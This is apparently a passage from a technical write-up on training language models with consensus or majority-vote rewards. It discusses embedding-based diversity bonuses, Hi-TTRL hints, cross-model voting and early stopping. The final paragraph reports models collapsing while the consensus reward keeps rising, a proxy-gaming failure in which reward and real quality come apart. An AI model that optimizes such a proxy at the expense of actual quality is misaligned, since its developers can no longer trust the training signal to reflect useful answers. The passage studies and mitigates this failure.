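Samples of free text may all be worded differently, so a diversity bonus can use embeddings instead of counts. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards answers for quality and for being far from the average vector of their group. The diversity bonus would work against a consensus reward based on the same embeddings, which is highest for the answer nearest to that average. The method turns the bonus off when the answers in a group are too similar, so it couldn't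 reverse a collapse that had already happened.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, try to keep agreement within a target range by giving the model hints while it generates answers, because both very low and very high agreement cause problems in majority-vote training. If the largest group of matching answers contains only 2 of 16, each of those two gets an advantage of about 2.6, so the model learns most from its least reliable votes. If all 16 agree, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing.

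The votes can also come from other models, as in *Co-RL*. This keeps training from just reinforcing the outputs a model already favors, as long as the models make different mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In the claim-consensus run, this could have raised the final ResearchQA score by up to 6 points, the gap between the best score and the last. But developers can't use the consensus reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising as the model collapses. They need a separate measure of quality, such as a small set of human references or ratings.
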